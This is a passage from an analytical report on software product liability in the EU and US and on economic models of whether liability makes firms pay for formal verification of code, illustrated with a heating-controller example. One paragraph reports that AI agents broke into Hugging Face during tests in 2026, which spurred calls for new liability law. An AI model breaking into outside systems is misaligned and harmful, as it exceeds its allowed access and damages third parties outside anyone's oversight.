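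A missing update can also defeat the defence. Suppose a researcher publishes a method in 2028 that lets strangers switch the heating off remotely. The firm could send a fix but doesn't, an attacker uses the method during a frost, and the pipes burst. The firm can't defend itself by showing that the controller was secure in 2027, because the defence fails if the defect is due to a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety. If the firm had sent the fix but the owner hadn't installed it, recital 51 suggests that the firm would not be liable for the missing fix.

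The same recital states that the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. Wagner calls this sentence a mystery, since a firm that must pay for the consequences of not updating is in effect under a duty to update. The two positions are compatible in practice, because the directive lets the owner claim compensation after the damage but not demand the update itself. The firm therefore has to revisit a security proof when someone finds a way around its assumptions about what an attacker can do.

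### The development-risk defence

Article 11 also contains the development-risk defence, under which a firm is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The defence best fits hazards that no known test would have revealed, such as a side effect of a new material.

The main judgment on the development risks defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Under the British law that implemented the 1985 directive, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a firm could escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

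The Commission lost because it could not point to any British judgment that had misapplied the law, and because the British act itself required courts to interpret it in line with the directive. But the standard the Court described for the defence is demanding. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced in any industry, provided it was accessible when the product went into circulation. What the producer actually knew is irrelevant, because the law presumes that it was informed.

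According to an article on Mondaq, the Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Tesauro, said that a study by an American university in an international English-language journal is accessible, but that similar research by an academic in Manchuria may not be if it is published in Chinese in a journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. The Court left cases between these extremes to national judges. Online search and machine translation have presumably made research like the Manchurian example much easier to find since 1997.

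Recital 52 of the new directive adopts the same standard, so the controller firm can't defend itself by arguing that thermostat makers don't use proof assistants. If aircraft or chip makers know how to find such an error, and their methods are accessible, the firm can't use its failure to find the error as a defence.

Under the 1985 rules, only knowledge at the time of sale counted. Article 11 of the new directive adds the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, and recital 52 mentions only that period. The most natural reading is that the defect must have remained undiscoverable for as long as the firm could send updates. But Article 11 joins the two times with "or", so a firm could argue that the earlier one is enough.

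A firm that sells across the EU can't rely on the defence everywhere, because some countries may not allow it. *Objections to the Development Risk Defence* (Stolker, 1990) describes a dispute over whether to include it in the 1985 directive, which ended in a compromise that let member states opt out. Finland and Luxembourg, for example, excluded it entirely. Article 18 allows states to keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. States can also introduce new exclusions, but only for specific categories of products, and the exclusions must be proportionate and justified by the public interest. A state must first notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion.

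### Whether AI narrows the defence

Cheap AI tools for proving code and finding bugs could make this defence harder for a firm to use, even if neither it nor its competitors used the tools. Under the 1997 judgment, the defence fails if accessible knowledge would have revealed the defect. A tool that anyone can buy is accessible, and it makes many more defects discoverable. If better tools appear in 2028, they count against a 2027 controller that still receives updates. A model that an AI company keeps for internal use would probably not count, just as the journal in Manchuria would not. This argument is an inference from the judgment, and no court has considered it.

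The best reply is that the defence hardly ever covered ordinary bugs. An experienced tester could always have found the faulty setpoint line. Article 11 refers to whether the defect could be discovered and doesn't mention reasonable cost, so making discovery cheaper changes little. An English judge went further in 2001, in a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from donated blood. The judge held that the defence failed because the risk was already known, even if no test could have found the virus in a particular bag. It is also well known that programs contain bugs, so a court could treat a hidden bug the same way.

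Proof tools also miss what their users don't think to specify. After the flood, it is easy to write down the property that the controller lacked and use a tool to find the error. The defence exists for cases in which the hazard was unknown beforehand, so no one could have written that specification and the tool would not have helped.

The reply is largely convincing. The defence already gave firms little protection for ordinary bugs, so AI does little to weaken it there. AI matters more for new kinds of security flaw. Once a tool on general sale can find such a flaw, a firm that still controls its product can hardly claim that the flaw was undiscoverable. AI also makes the defence harder to prove in practice, because the burden of proof is on the firm and an expert for the owner could run a tool from the relevant period on the old code and find the error in front of the court.

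A firm may still gain something from using the best tools. A study for the European Commission from the early 2000s concluded that the defence protects incentives to innovate and pushes firms to keep up with state-of-the-art knowledge. A dated log showing that the leading tools found nothing would be some evidence that the defect was undiscoverable, but it would not be conclusive, since the firm may have given the tools the wrong specification. The tools help the firm more by reducing the number of defects it ships.

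### The evidence in the heating-controller case

The value of each item depends on the stage of the case. "Legal text" covers both the articles and the recitals.

| Evidence | Provision | Whom it helps, and how much | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the setpoint stays between 5 and 30 | Article 7 (defect) | The firm, a little: it rules out one error but doesn't show that the design was safe enough | Inference |
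| The same proof, used as a rebuttal | Article 10 (presumptions) | The firm, moderately; strongly if proofs cover all the software | Legal text for the right to rebut; inference for the weight |
| The firm's specification, if the code violates it | Article 7 | The owner, strongly | Inference from commentary on manufacturing defects |
| Provenance record that ties the installed update to the verified code | Article 10 | The firm, little alone, but the proof may be worthless without it | Inference |
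| Provenance record that identifies every version with the faulty line | Article 7 | Owners of those versions, strongly; the firm, moderately, for its other versions | Legal text on production series; inference for software |
| Review log that shows careful work | Article 7 | The firm, hardly at all | Commentary |
| Review log that mentions the missing frost limit | Articles 7 and 9 (disclosure) | The owner, strongly | Inference |
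| Any relevant record that the firm fails to disclose | Articles 9 and 10 | The owner, strongly: the court presumes a defect | Legal text |
| Proof that the January version was sound | Article 11 (defences) | The firm, not at all if the February update caused the damage | Legal text |
| Evidence that the firm never sent a necessary security fix | Article 11 | The owner, strongly: the firm can't argue that the defect arose later | Legal text |
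| Dated log in which the best available tools found nothing | Article 11 | The firm, a little, where national law allows the development-risk defence | Inference |

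## Other liability and security rules in the EU and the United States

Under the Product Liability Directive, a firm is liable when its product turns out to be unsafe, and having followed a careful process does little to protect it. The EU's main security law mostly rewards a documented process. American law rewards neither process nor outcome for much of the software on sale. A proof is evidence about the outcome, so where the law requires only a good process, a firm can usually comply with something cheaper.

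### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most connected hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU, from operating systems to toys. Cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own security rules. A firm that breaches the act's main requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The act doesn't provide compensation to anyone harmed.

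Under the essential requirements in Annex I, a product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, have secure default settings and protect data from manipulation. The manufacturer's duties include testing security regularly, fixing vulnerabilities without delay and drawing up an SBOM.

The SBOM has to cover only top-level dependencies. If the heating controller uses a networking library that uses a compression library, the firm must list only the networking library. The firm doesn't have to record whether a person or an AI model wrote its own code, so this duty creates little demand for fuller provenance records. It also doesn't have to share the SBOM with customers, although an authority may request it.

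The act concerns security, not correctness in general. It hardly applies if the owner of the flat asks for 3 degrees and the faulty setpoint function lets the pipes freeze, because there is no attacker. It would apply if a stranger could send the same request over the internet.

Before selling the controller, the firm has to assess its security risks, compile a technical file and declare that the product conforms. For most products, the firm can carry out this assessment itself. The rules are stricter for products that the act lists as important:

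- Makers of browsers, operating systems or smart door locks can assess themselves only if they fully apply recognised standards or hold a suitable certificate.
- Makers of firewalls always need an outside assessor or a certificate.

Smartcards and a few other critical products face rules at least as strict as those for firewalls. The heating controller is not on any of these lists.

The technical file could also matter in a liability case. Under the directive alone, a firm could keep few records, but the act requires it to keep its security risk assessment and security test reports for at least ten years. A court could probably order the firm to disclose them to an injured owner.

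Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Controllers sold before then are exempt unless the firm substantially modifies them, but later units of the same model must comply.

The reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*), and also cover products already on the market. If the firm learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw to switch off its customers' heating, it must send the authorities an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Under the act, reporting alone doesn't increase a firm's liability.

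### Formal verification in the act and its standards

Neither the essential requirements nor the list of documents for the technical file mentions formal verification. The file must include test reports and relevant details of how the firm ensured that the product complies. A firm could therefore include a proof, but it would still need the test reports.

Technical standards will supply most of the detail. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. As of July 2026, the EU had published no such reference under the act, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The consultancy IBF Solutions reported that the first general standards, in the EN 40000 series, were scheduled to be ratified on 2 November.

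One of these standards sets out how a firm should manage security risks. Compliance & Risks, a compliance software vendor, says it covers general principles, risk assessment and activities for each stage of a product's life. These requirements are general enough to let a firm choose its methods. An engineer could use a proof to show that a security measure works, but a test report would probably do as well and cost less.

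EU law comes closest to rewarding proofs in EUCC, a certification scheme based on an international standard called the Common Criteria. The highest of the standard's seven assurance levels calls for a formally verified design. iTeh, a standards portal, lists evaluation under EUCC among the expectations for smartcards. But under the Cyber Resilience Act, a certificate at the level "substantial" or higher can replace an outside assessment. A product can reach that level without a proof, so even under EUCC a proof gives a firm little more than weaker evidence would.

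This could change if proofs become common. Outside assessors must keep up with the state of the art and consider whether products they have approved still comply. If AI made it routine to prove that a lock's software rejects forged commands, an assessor might begin to expect such a proof. Member states can't add a requirement for proofs to products on the general market, but public and private buyers can set stricter conditions for what they buy.

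### The rise and withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, alongside the revision of the Product Liability Directive. The proposal was meant to help people harmed by AI systems bring claims under national law, where they usually have to prove fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, describes two main measures. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the harm, though the defendant could have rebutted this.

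Since these claims depended on fault, evidence of careful work would have helped a firm more than it does under the Product Liability Directive. A record that two engineers had checked an AI agent's update could have helped the firm show it wasn't careless. A proof could have done the same, but the firm might not have needed one.

Parliament paused its work until the EU had adopted the AI Act, its general law on AI. In September 2024, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on software liability. Such a regulation would have mattered more for AI-written code, because the proposal covered only AI systems, and an ordinary heating program isn't one even if an AI model wrote it.

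The Commission instead announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. IT Pro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* quotes its reason as "no foreseeable agreement". That May, Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The withdrawal became official on 6 October. On 3 December, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against challenging it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

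### The dispute over reviving it

The debate returned after AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, members of the European Parliament then argued that people and businesses lacked protection when AI companies' experiments harmed them (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

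Parliament debated the issue on 22 October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Van Sparrentak wants a new law that also covers the development and testing of AI.

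Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued in an interview that fines under the act punish companies but don't compensate victims, who may still struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system has acted autonomously.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Kokalari argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules, and that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela, giving the Commission's position, noted that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability, and blamed the withdrawal on reluctance among national governments.

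The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP who was in charge of the original file, had joined Benifei in asking the Commission to bring it back, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Voss's argument was partly about business. In Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he points out that the EU has 27 different national liability laws, which a directive could bring together.

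Benifei is right that the existing laws leave a gap. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't claim under the Product Liability Directive even if the agents had been a finished product on the market. But Síkela's account suggests a new proposal could fail for the same reason as the old one.

A new law that copied the 2022 proposal would mainly reward evidence of care. Bertolini's 2025 study for Parliament instead recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*). Strict liability would give firms more reason to pay for proofs. For now, firms cannot plan around either version.

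### Why product liability rarely reaches American software

American courts have held makers of physical products strictly liable since the 1960s. Before then, manufacturers often relied on disclaimers like those in software licences. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* recounts how courts rejected these disclaimers for physical products but not for software.

One reason is the legal meaning of "product". The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of American law, defines a product mainly as tangible personal property. A heating controller clearly qualifies, and its software is part of it, but a stand-alone accounting program may not qualify.

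Even if a court accepts that a program is a product, the economic loss rule still blocks most claims about business software. The rule bars compensation for pure economic loss, which in product cases includes damage to the product itself and the resulting lost profits. The US Supreme Court adopted it for maritime law in *East River* (1986), in which faulty turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves.

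Suppose the same heating controller fails and floods an American company's office. The company can claim for its floor and furniture, because the rule allows claims for damage to other property. American law is more generous here than the EU directive, which excludes companies. If the office is merely too cold to work in for a day, the company has no product liability claim in either place.

A vendor of stand-alone software may avoid liability even after a large breach. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in a file-transfer program from Progress Software, and the breach affected more than 40 million people. Dark Reading's *Software Security* later reported that Progress had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses and intended to collect the full $15 million from its cyber-insurance policy. A class action for negligence and breach of contract was still pending.

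A few recent developments point the other way, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed, treating the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design and not the ideas its chatbot expressed. A claim about a faulty heating program would concern its design. But this was an early ruling by a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. The economic loss rule also wasn't an obstacle, because someone had died.

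In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would class AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. The bill could affect the developer of an AI coding tool. A conventional program written with the tool would probably not count as an AI system, so the bill would have less effect on the firm that sells the program.

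### The federal plan and Dempsey's proposal

The Biden administration tried to change the rules for software more generally. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 aimed to shift liability to companies that fail to take reasonable precautions (Pell and Dempsey, 2024, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*). *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024) says the plan relied on a standard of care, which defines how careful a firm has to be, and a safe harbour from liability. The plan needed legislation, but Congress had passed none by the time the administration left office in January 2025.

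The most detailed proposal from this period came from Jim Dempsey of Stanford University. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey argues that existing frameworks for secure development are too vague to serve as a legal standard, and that liability should begin with the product rather than the process these frameworks describe. The proposal therefore starts with a floor, a list of flaws that no product should contain. In *Stanford’s Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*, Livesay (2024) reports that regulators would draw up this list from common flaws that attackers routinely exploit.

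Programmers have known about the flaw called path traversal for decades. A program is supposed to let a visitor read files in one folder, but the visitor adds "../" to the file name, which means "go up one folder", and reaches private files elsewhere. Under Dempsey's proposal, a firm that shipped software with such a flaw could not defend itself by arguing that its development process was careful.

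Schneier's *On Software Liabilities* summarises the proposal in *Standards for Software Liability* as dividing flaws into three groups. Vendors should find and fix the easy ones, which form the floor, and nobody can reasonably expect them to find the hardest. Courts would have to deal with those in the middle, as they already do for cars and buildings. A safe harbour would protect a firm from liability for flaws above the floor if it followed an approved development process. The proposal's stated aims include keeping litigation costs down and encouraging better security.

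Schneier supports the idea, but some of the blog's readers were less convinced. Robert Thau objected that a firm can understand a kind of flaw without being able to detect every instance of it. This is a good argument against a floor if firms rely on testing, but a weaker one if they can use proofs. A proof can show that no file name a visitor sends will lead outside the permitted folder, provided its assumptions about the operating system are right.

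The specification for such a proof is also much the same for every program, so a regulator or standards body could write most of it once. No one could do that for a requirement like "the heating keeps the pipes from freezing", which depends on the building and boiler. The floor is therefore the part of Dempsey's proposal most likely to create demand for proofs. Proofs would still have to compete with cheaper methods, such as a programming library that makes path traversal impossible.

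### Whether a safe harbour would raise demand for proof

A safe harbour based on process could easily have the opposite effect. Another of Schneier's readers called it "one big loophole" and compared it to a hospital that follows every procedure while the patient dies.

Suppose an American firm sells heating controllers and expects attackers to cause $200,000 of damage through flaws in them. It could spend $20,000 on proofs that would prevent half of this damage. If the firm is liable for all the damage, the proofs would save it $100,000. Now suppose that following a $30,000 checklist protects the firm from all liability. It will follow the checklist and then have no financial reason to buy the proofs, even though they would still prevent half the damage.

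Dempsey's floor would preserve some of the incentive. If flaws on the list cause 60% of the damage, the firm remains liable for $120,000 even after following the checklist. Proofs that halve this amount save it $60,000, so they are still worth buying. But if the listed flaws cause only 10% of the damage, the proofs save $10,000 and the firm won't buy them. (All these figures are invented.) With a short list, most firms would do no more than follow the checklist.

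The best argument for a safe harbour is that many firms now do less than the checklist would require. A lawsuit is a distant and uncertain threat, whereas a firm can be fairly sure of what it gains by following a published list of practices. A safe harbour might therefore raise standards at the least careful firms while weakening the incentive for the most careful ones to go further. Since the firms most likely to buy proofs are probably already careful, a safe harbour would do little to increase demand for verifiable code.

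Lawmakers could avoid the problem by accepting a proof as one way to qualify. A court can check a proof by running the proof checker, which is easier than deciding whether a firm followed its stated process. But lawmakers would have to specify what a firm must prove. Otherwise, a firm could qualify by proving something trivial, much as a function that always returns 5 satisfies a badly written specification for the thermostat.

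Since 2018, a safe harbour in Ohio law has given companies a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if they reasonably follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's. These frameworks consist mainly of recommended practices and don't require formal proofs. The Ohio law covers companies that hold data, not software makers as such, but legislators would likely take a similar approach to software. A software safe harbour would therefore probably create more demand for records of compliance than for proofs.

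### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Harm covered | What proof or records earn the producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product causes harm | Injury, and damage to private individuals' property and data | A proof can help rebut a presumption of defectiveness; records of careful work earn little |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A product or its maker breaches security or reporting duties | None: authorities impose fines | Test reports and an SBOM are compulsory; a proof can support them but earns no special credit |
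| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Fault leads to harm from an AI system | Whatever national law compensates | Either could have helped show that the firm was careful |
| US contract law | The vendor breaks a promise in the contract | Whatever the contract allows, often no more than the licence fee | Little, unless the customer has negotiated for them |
| US negligence law | Carelessness causes harm | Injury and property damage, but rarely pure economic loss | Either can help show reasonable care |
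| US strict product liability | A defective product causes harm, if the software counts as a product | Injury and damage to other property, including business property | A proof can help show that the product was not defective; records of careful work earn little |
| Dempsey's floor (proposed) | A product contains a listed flaw | Left to legislation | A proof can show that the flaw is absent; a good process is no defence |
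| Dempsey's safe harbour (proposed) | A product has another flaw and its maker did not follow an approved process | Left to legislation | Records of the process earn protection; a proof does so only if the rules accept it |

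## Economic models of what liability makes firms do

Liability creates demand for proofs only if it makes proof the cheapest way for a firm to deal with its risks. Since about 1970, economists have modeled this kind of choice as a firm weighing the cost of care against the harm it would have to pay for. For the heating controller, the model suggests that liability's effect ranges from large to almost none, depending on the price of proof.

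### The standard model of care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard version. Suppose a firm spends x on care. An accident causes harm h, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, though by less and less. The expected cost to society is:

```
x + p(x)h
```

x* is the spending that minimises this sum. At x*, the last euro spent on care prevents exactly one euro of expected harm. Another €1,000 of testing isn't worth buying if it would prevent only €600 of expected harm.

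Under strict liability, the firm pays for both its care and the harm it causes. Its costs therefore equal the total cost to society, so it minimises them by choosing the socially optimal level of care, x*.

Suppose a court applying negligence requires care of exactly x*. A firm that spends less must pay for its accidents, which brings its total cost above x*, and no firm gains by spending more than x*. The firm therefore chooses x*, and victims bear whatever harm remains. In the simplest case, negligence and strict liability produce the same care.

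### Where strict liability and negligence differ

The rules stop giving the same result when courts lack information. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it also has to work out x* and observe what the firm did. Shavell points out that a court can't require a precaution it can't observe, so negligence gives a firm no reason to take it. Under strict liability the firm still has a reason, because the precaution reduces the compensation it pays.

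If judges accept a documented review as sufficient care, a firm facing only negligence claims gains nothing by doing more, just as with a safe harbour. But an unsettled standard can make firms take too much care, to protect themselves in case a court misjudges what they did. Some firms might buy proofs for this protection, although extra paperwork would usually be cheaper.

Strict liability and negligence also differ in how much risky activity they lead to. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of taxi drivers who always drive carefully but still hit an occasional pedestrian. Under negligence they pay nothing for these accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many taxi rides. Under strict liability, fares include the expected harm and demand falls.

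For heating controllers, the effect on price would be small. If a controller causes €2 of expected damage over its life, strict liability adds about €2 to its price. The effect on the number of updates may matter more. Under negligence, a firm that always follows an accepted process owes no extra damages for shipping ten times as many updates, even if each one carries a small risk. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm that each update causes. AI makes code cheaper to write, so firms could ship more updates and this difference could grow.

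The need for liability also depends on what customers know. In Shavell's restaurant example, diners who know the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant avoid the dirty ones, and liability is unnecessary. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more for it, so without liability no restaurant takes enough care.

Most software buyers are like the diners who know only the average. A machine-checkable proof could change this for a large customer that can run the proof checker and understand the specification, though a household choosing a thermostat is unlikely to do either. Some large customers might therefore want proofs even without liability.

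### Why firms pay for only part of the harm

These results assume that the firm pays for all the harm it causes. In practice it pays a share, s, usually less than 1. The directive doesn't cover companies' losses or pure economic loss, for example, and many victims with valid claims will never bring them.

In Shavell's example, an accident costs the victim 100 and a lawsuit would cost 200. Nobody sues, so the injurer has no reason to spend 1 on a precaution that would prevent 99% of such accidents. If victims did sue, the expected total of care, harm and legal costs would fall from 100 to 4. Software can easily cause losses of this kind, which are small for each person and cheap to prevent. One remedy is to raise damages. If only a quarter of injurers pay, those who do should pay four times the harm. The directive only compensates victims for their losses, so it doesn't raise damages in this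 way.

Some firms are too small to pay for all the harm they cause. This problem could be severe for software, because every copy contains the same error and a single event can trigger all the claims at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update causes €40m of damage, so the expected harm is €4m. A start-up with €1m of assets can't lose more than €1m, so its expected loss is only €0.1m, or 2.5% of the expected harm. A negligence rule gives small firms a somewhat stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that takes the required care avoids liability altogether. That can be worth the expense even if the firm could pay only part of a judgment.

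A fully insured firm still chooses x* if the insurer can observe its care and adjusts the premium accordingly, because being careful then saves the firm money. If the insurer can't observe care, a fully insured firm gains nothing from taking more of it. Insurers in Shavell's model therefore cover only part of the loss, which leaves the firm some reason to be careful. A proof might help an insurer observe care, since checking it takes little effort, but someone would still have to judge whether the firm proved anything relevant to the claims.

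Users can sometimes prevent the harm themselves, for example by installing a safety update. If strict liability compensated them whatever they did, they would have no financial reason to do so. Reducing compensation for careless victims restores that reason, and the directive allows courts to do this. The reduction also lowers the firm's share of the loss, but this is sensible where the user could have avoided the damage at a lower cost than the firm.

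Several firms may also contribute to the same accident. If a controller firm and its software supplier each bear half of a €100,000 loss, neither will spend €70,000 on a precaution that would prevent all of it. A negligence rule can avoid this, as William Landes and Richard Posner showed in 1980, because if only one firm is careless, it bears the whole loss. Under strict liability, the two firms can solve the problem by contract, for example by agreeing to share the cost of a proof.

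These factors multiply. If half the harm falls within the directive and victims recover 40% of that half, the firm's share of the harm is 0.2. If an insurer then covers 80% of every claim at a premium that does not depend on the firm's level of care, the share falls to 0.04.

### Testing, review or proof

Suppose a firm sells two million heating controllers and, with testing alone, one in 10,000 floods a flat. At €20,000 per flood, the expected harm is €4m. A careful human review would cost another €0.3m and remove 40% of the harm, which leaves €2.4m. A proof would remove 90%, leaving €0.4m, and cost C. (All these numbers are invented.) In millions of euros, the firm expects to pay:

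```
testing alone:   4s
review:          0.3 + 2.4s
proof:           C + 0.4s
```

Proof is cheaper than testing alone if s is greater than C/3.6, and cheaper than review if s is greater than (C − 0.3)/2. The firm buys the proof only if both conditions hold.

At C = €3m, the second condition requires a share above 1.35, so even a firm that pays for all the harm would choose review. Review would cost that firm €2.7m in total, and proof would cost it €3.4m. At C = €1m, the firm buys the proof if its share is above 0.35. At C = €0.2m, proof costs less than review and prevents more harm, so the firm chooses between proof and testing, and buys the proof if its share is above about 0.06.

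| Cost of proof | Firm only tests if s is | Firm pays for review if s is | Firm pays for proof if s is |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3m | below 0.19 | above 0.19 | never high enough |
| €1m | below 0.19 | between 0.19 and 0.35 | above 0.35 |
| €0.2m | below 0.06 | never | above 0.06 |

Even without liability, the firm bears some of the harm through refunds and lost customers. Suppose its share is 10% without liability and 60% with it. The firm would then pay up to €0.36m for a proof without liability and up to €1.5m with it, so liability changes its decision only if the proof costs between those two amounts.

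Under negligence, the result depends on what care the court requires. If the court accepts review as sufficient, a firm that reviews its code pays no compensation and won't buy a proof that costs more than the review. If the court requires a proof costing €1m, the firm buys one once its share exceeds 0.29. This threshold is slightly lower than the 0.35 under strict liability because a firm that meets the negligence standard doesn't pay for any harm the proof fails to prevent.

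In this model, Kleppmann's two reasons why proof has been rare are that it costs a lot (a high C) and that firms bear little of the loss from defects (a low s). For most systems, C was too high even for a firm that bore the whole loss (s = 1), so liability alone could not have created much demand for proof.

Kleppmann expects AI to reduce C dramatically, and his prediction that formal verification will become common doesn't depend on liability. The model supports this view if costs fall far enough. When C is €0.2m, a modest fear of losing customers is enough to make firms verify their code. Liability would matter most while costs are still falling, and for products whose proofs remain moderately expensive. Kleppmann suspects that the last obstacle will be culture, because developers will be slow to notice that proof has become practical. Liability might help them notice sooner by giving managers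 a reason to look into it, but the model doesn't include this effect because it assumes that firms already know their options.

### Changing the assumptions

Other invented numbers would give different thresholds. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how high the firm's share must be before the firm buys a proof.

| Assumption | Proof costs €1m | Proof costs €0.2m |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.35 | 0.06 |
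| AI makes review cheaper and better: it costs €0.1m and removes 70% of the harm | Never | 0.13 |
| The specification misses more, so proof removes only 60% of the harm | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| The firm sells a tenth as many controllers | Never | 0.56 |
| Twelve updates each need €50,000 of new proof work | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The largest changes come from better review and lower sales. AI may improve review as quickly as it improves proof, in which case liability would mostly create demand for review. A proof costs about the same whether the firm sells two hundred thousand controllers or two million, while the expected harm grows with sales. Makers of popular products, and of components that many products share, are therefore the most likely to buy proofs.

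C also includes the cost of writing and checking the specification, which may fall more slowly than the cost of the proof itself. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and verified, identifies specification as the new bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue more broadly in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work falls as computing power grows, but human time limits how much people can verify. They conclude that firms will find it profitable to deploy unverified systems while others bear much of the risk, and they want liability to make the firms bear it.

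They also warn that an AI system that checks another may miss the same errors. This applies less to a proof checker, which follows fixed rules of logic, than to a specification written by an AI model. If people have to specify what the controller should do, at a cost of €0.5m, C can't fall below that amount however cheap the proof becomes. The firm would then need a share of at least 0.14.

The example treats review and proof as alternatives, but a firm could buy both. After a proof, only €0.4m of expected harm remains, so even for a firm that pays for all the harm, a €0.3m review is worthwhile only if it removes more than three quarters of what remains. A firm that buys a proof will therefore be tempted to drop the review. Kleppmann counts dropping the review as a benefit of proof, but it is also a risk, because a human reader might notice that the specification is wrong.

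This arithmetic does not establish a real firm's share. There are no judgments under the directive, so nobody can observe how often claims succeed. A manager also may not know whether a proof would remove 60% of the harm or 90%. The model can rank the firm's options given these numbers, but it assumes that the firm knows them and acts on them.

### Models made for software

Models built specifically for software are less favourable to liability. In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, August and Tunca (2011) compared making vendors liable for users' losses from attacks, making them liable for what users spend on installing patches, and having the government set a security standard. They assumed that many users don't install patches because doing so takes time and money, and that these users also endanger others because attacks spread between connected computers. August explains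 both assumptions in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*.

The results depend on how common zero-day attacks are, meaning attacks that exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch:

- In the short run, when the vendor can't change the software's security, making it pay for users' losses does not improve overall welfare.
- In the long run, when the vendor can invest in security, liability for losses can raise both investment and welfare if zero-day attacks are sufficiently rare. It remains ineffective if they are common.
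- If zero-day attacks are rare enough, a government standard can work better than either kind of liability.
- If they are common and patching isn't too expensive, the best policy is to make the vendor pay part of users' patching costs.

Liability for losses performs poorly because the vendor can reduce its exposure by raising the price so that fewer people use the software. Even when the vendor also invests more in security, the loss to people priced out can outweigh the gain from better security.

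The faulty setpoint function doesn't fit these assumptions. It floods a flat whether or not the neighbours have installed their updates, and the firm may install the update itself at no cost to the owner. The standard model is a better guide to such errors. August and Tunca's objection is stronger for a flaw that lets attackers take over thousands of controllers, but even then, automatic updates would reduce the patching problem on which many of their results depend.

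Patching also creates a timing problem. *Security Patch Management* models a vendor that decides when to release patches and a customer that decides when to install them. In the model, liability alone can't produce the best outcome for society unless the two schedules already match, but sharing the cost of patches may. Proofs could reduce the number of patches needed, but the model is about handling flaws after release.

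Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay (2011), in *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, studied a monopolist and found that how well liability works depends heavily on whether customers' losses differ. A simple example suggests why. Suppose every customer has a 5% chance of losing €100, and they all know it. With liability, the vendor adds €5 to the price and each customer gets back €5 on average, so nothing important changes. But if half the customers would lose €10 and the other half €190, the same €5 increase is a bad deal for the first half and a good one for the second. Liability then changes who buys the software and what the vendor gains from making it secure. Patches can help whether or not losses differ, provided they are cheap to develop or install.

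In an earlier version of this work, part of the dissertation *Essays on Software Market*, Kim (2007) found that liability guarantees neither better security nor a larger total benefit to society. In a related model in the same dissertation, a monopolist wouldn't volunteer to share its customers' losses. But when the government made it share them at a certain level, it had a reason to improve its product, and this worked better when the same spending on security prevented more harm. Liability should therefore become more effective if AI makes proofs cheaper, at least in this model.

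These models treat security as a quantity that a vendor can buy more or less of, so they can't predict whether the vendor would choose a proof over a review. In these models, a firm facing liability may simply sell less, a response that the controller example leaves out.

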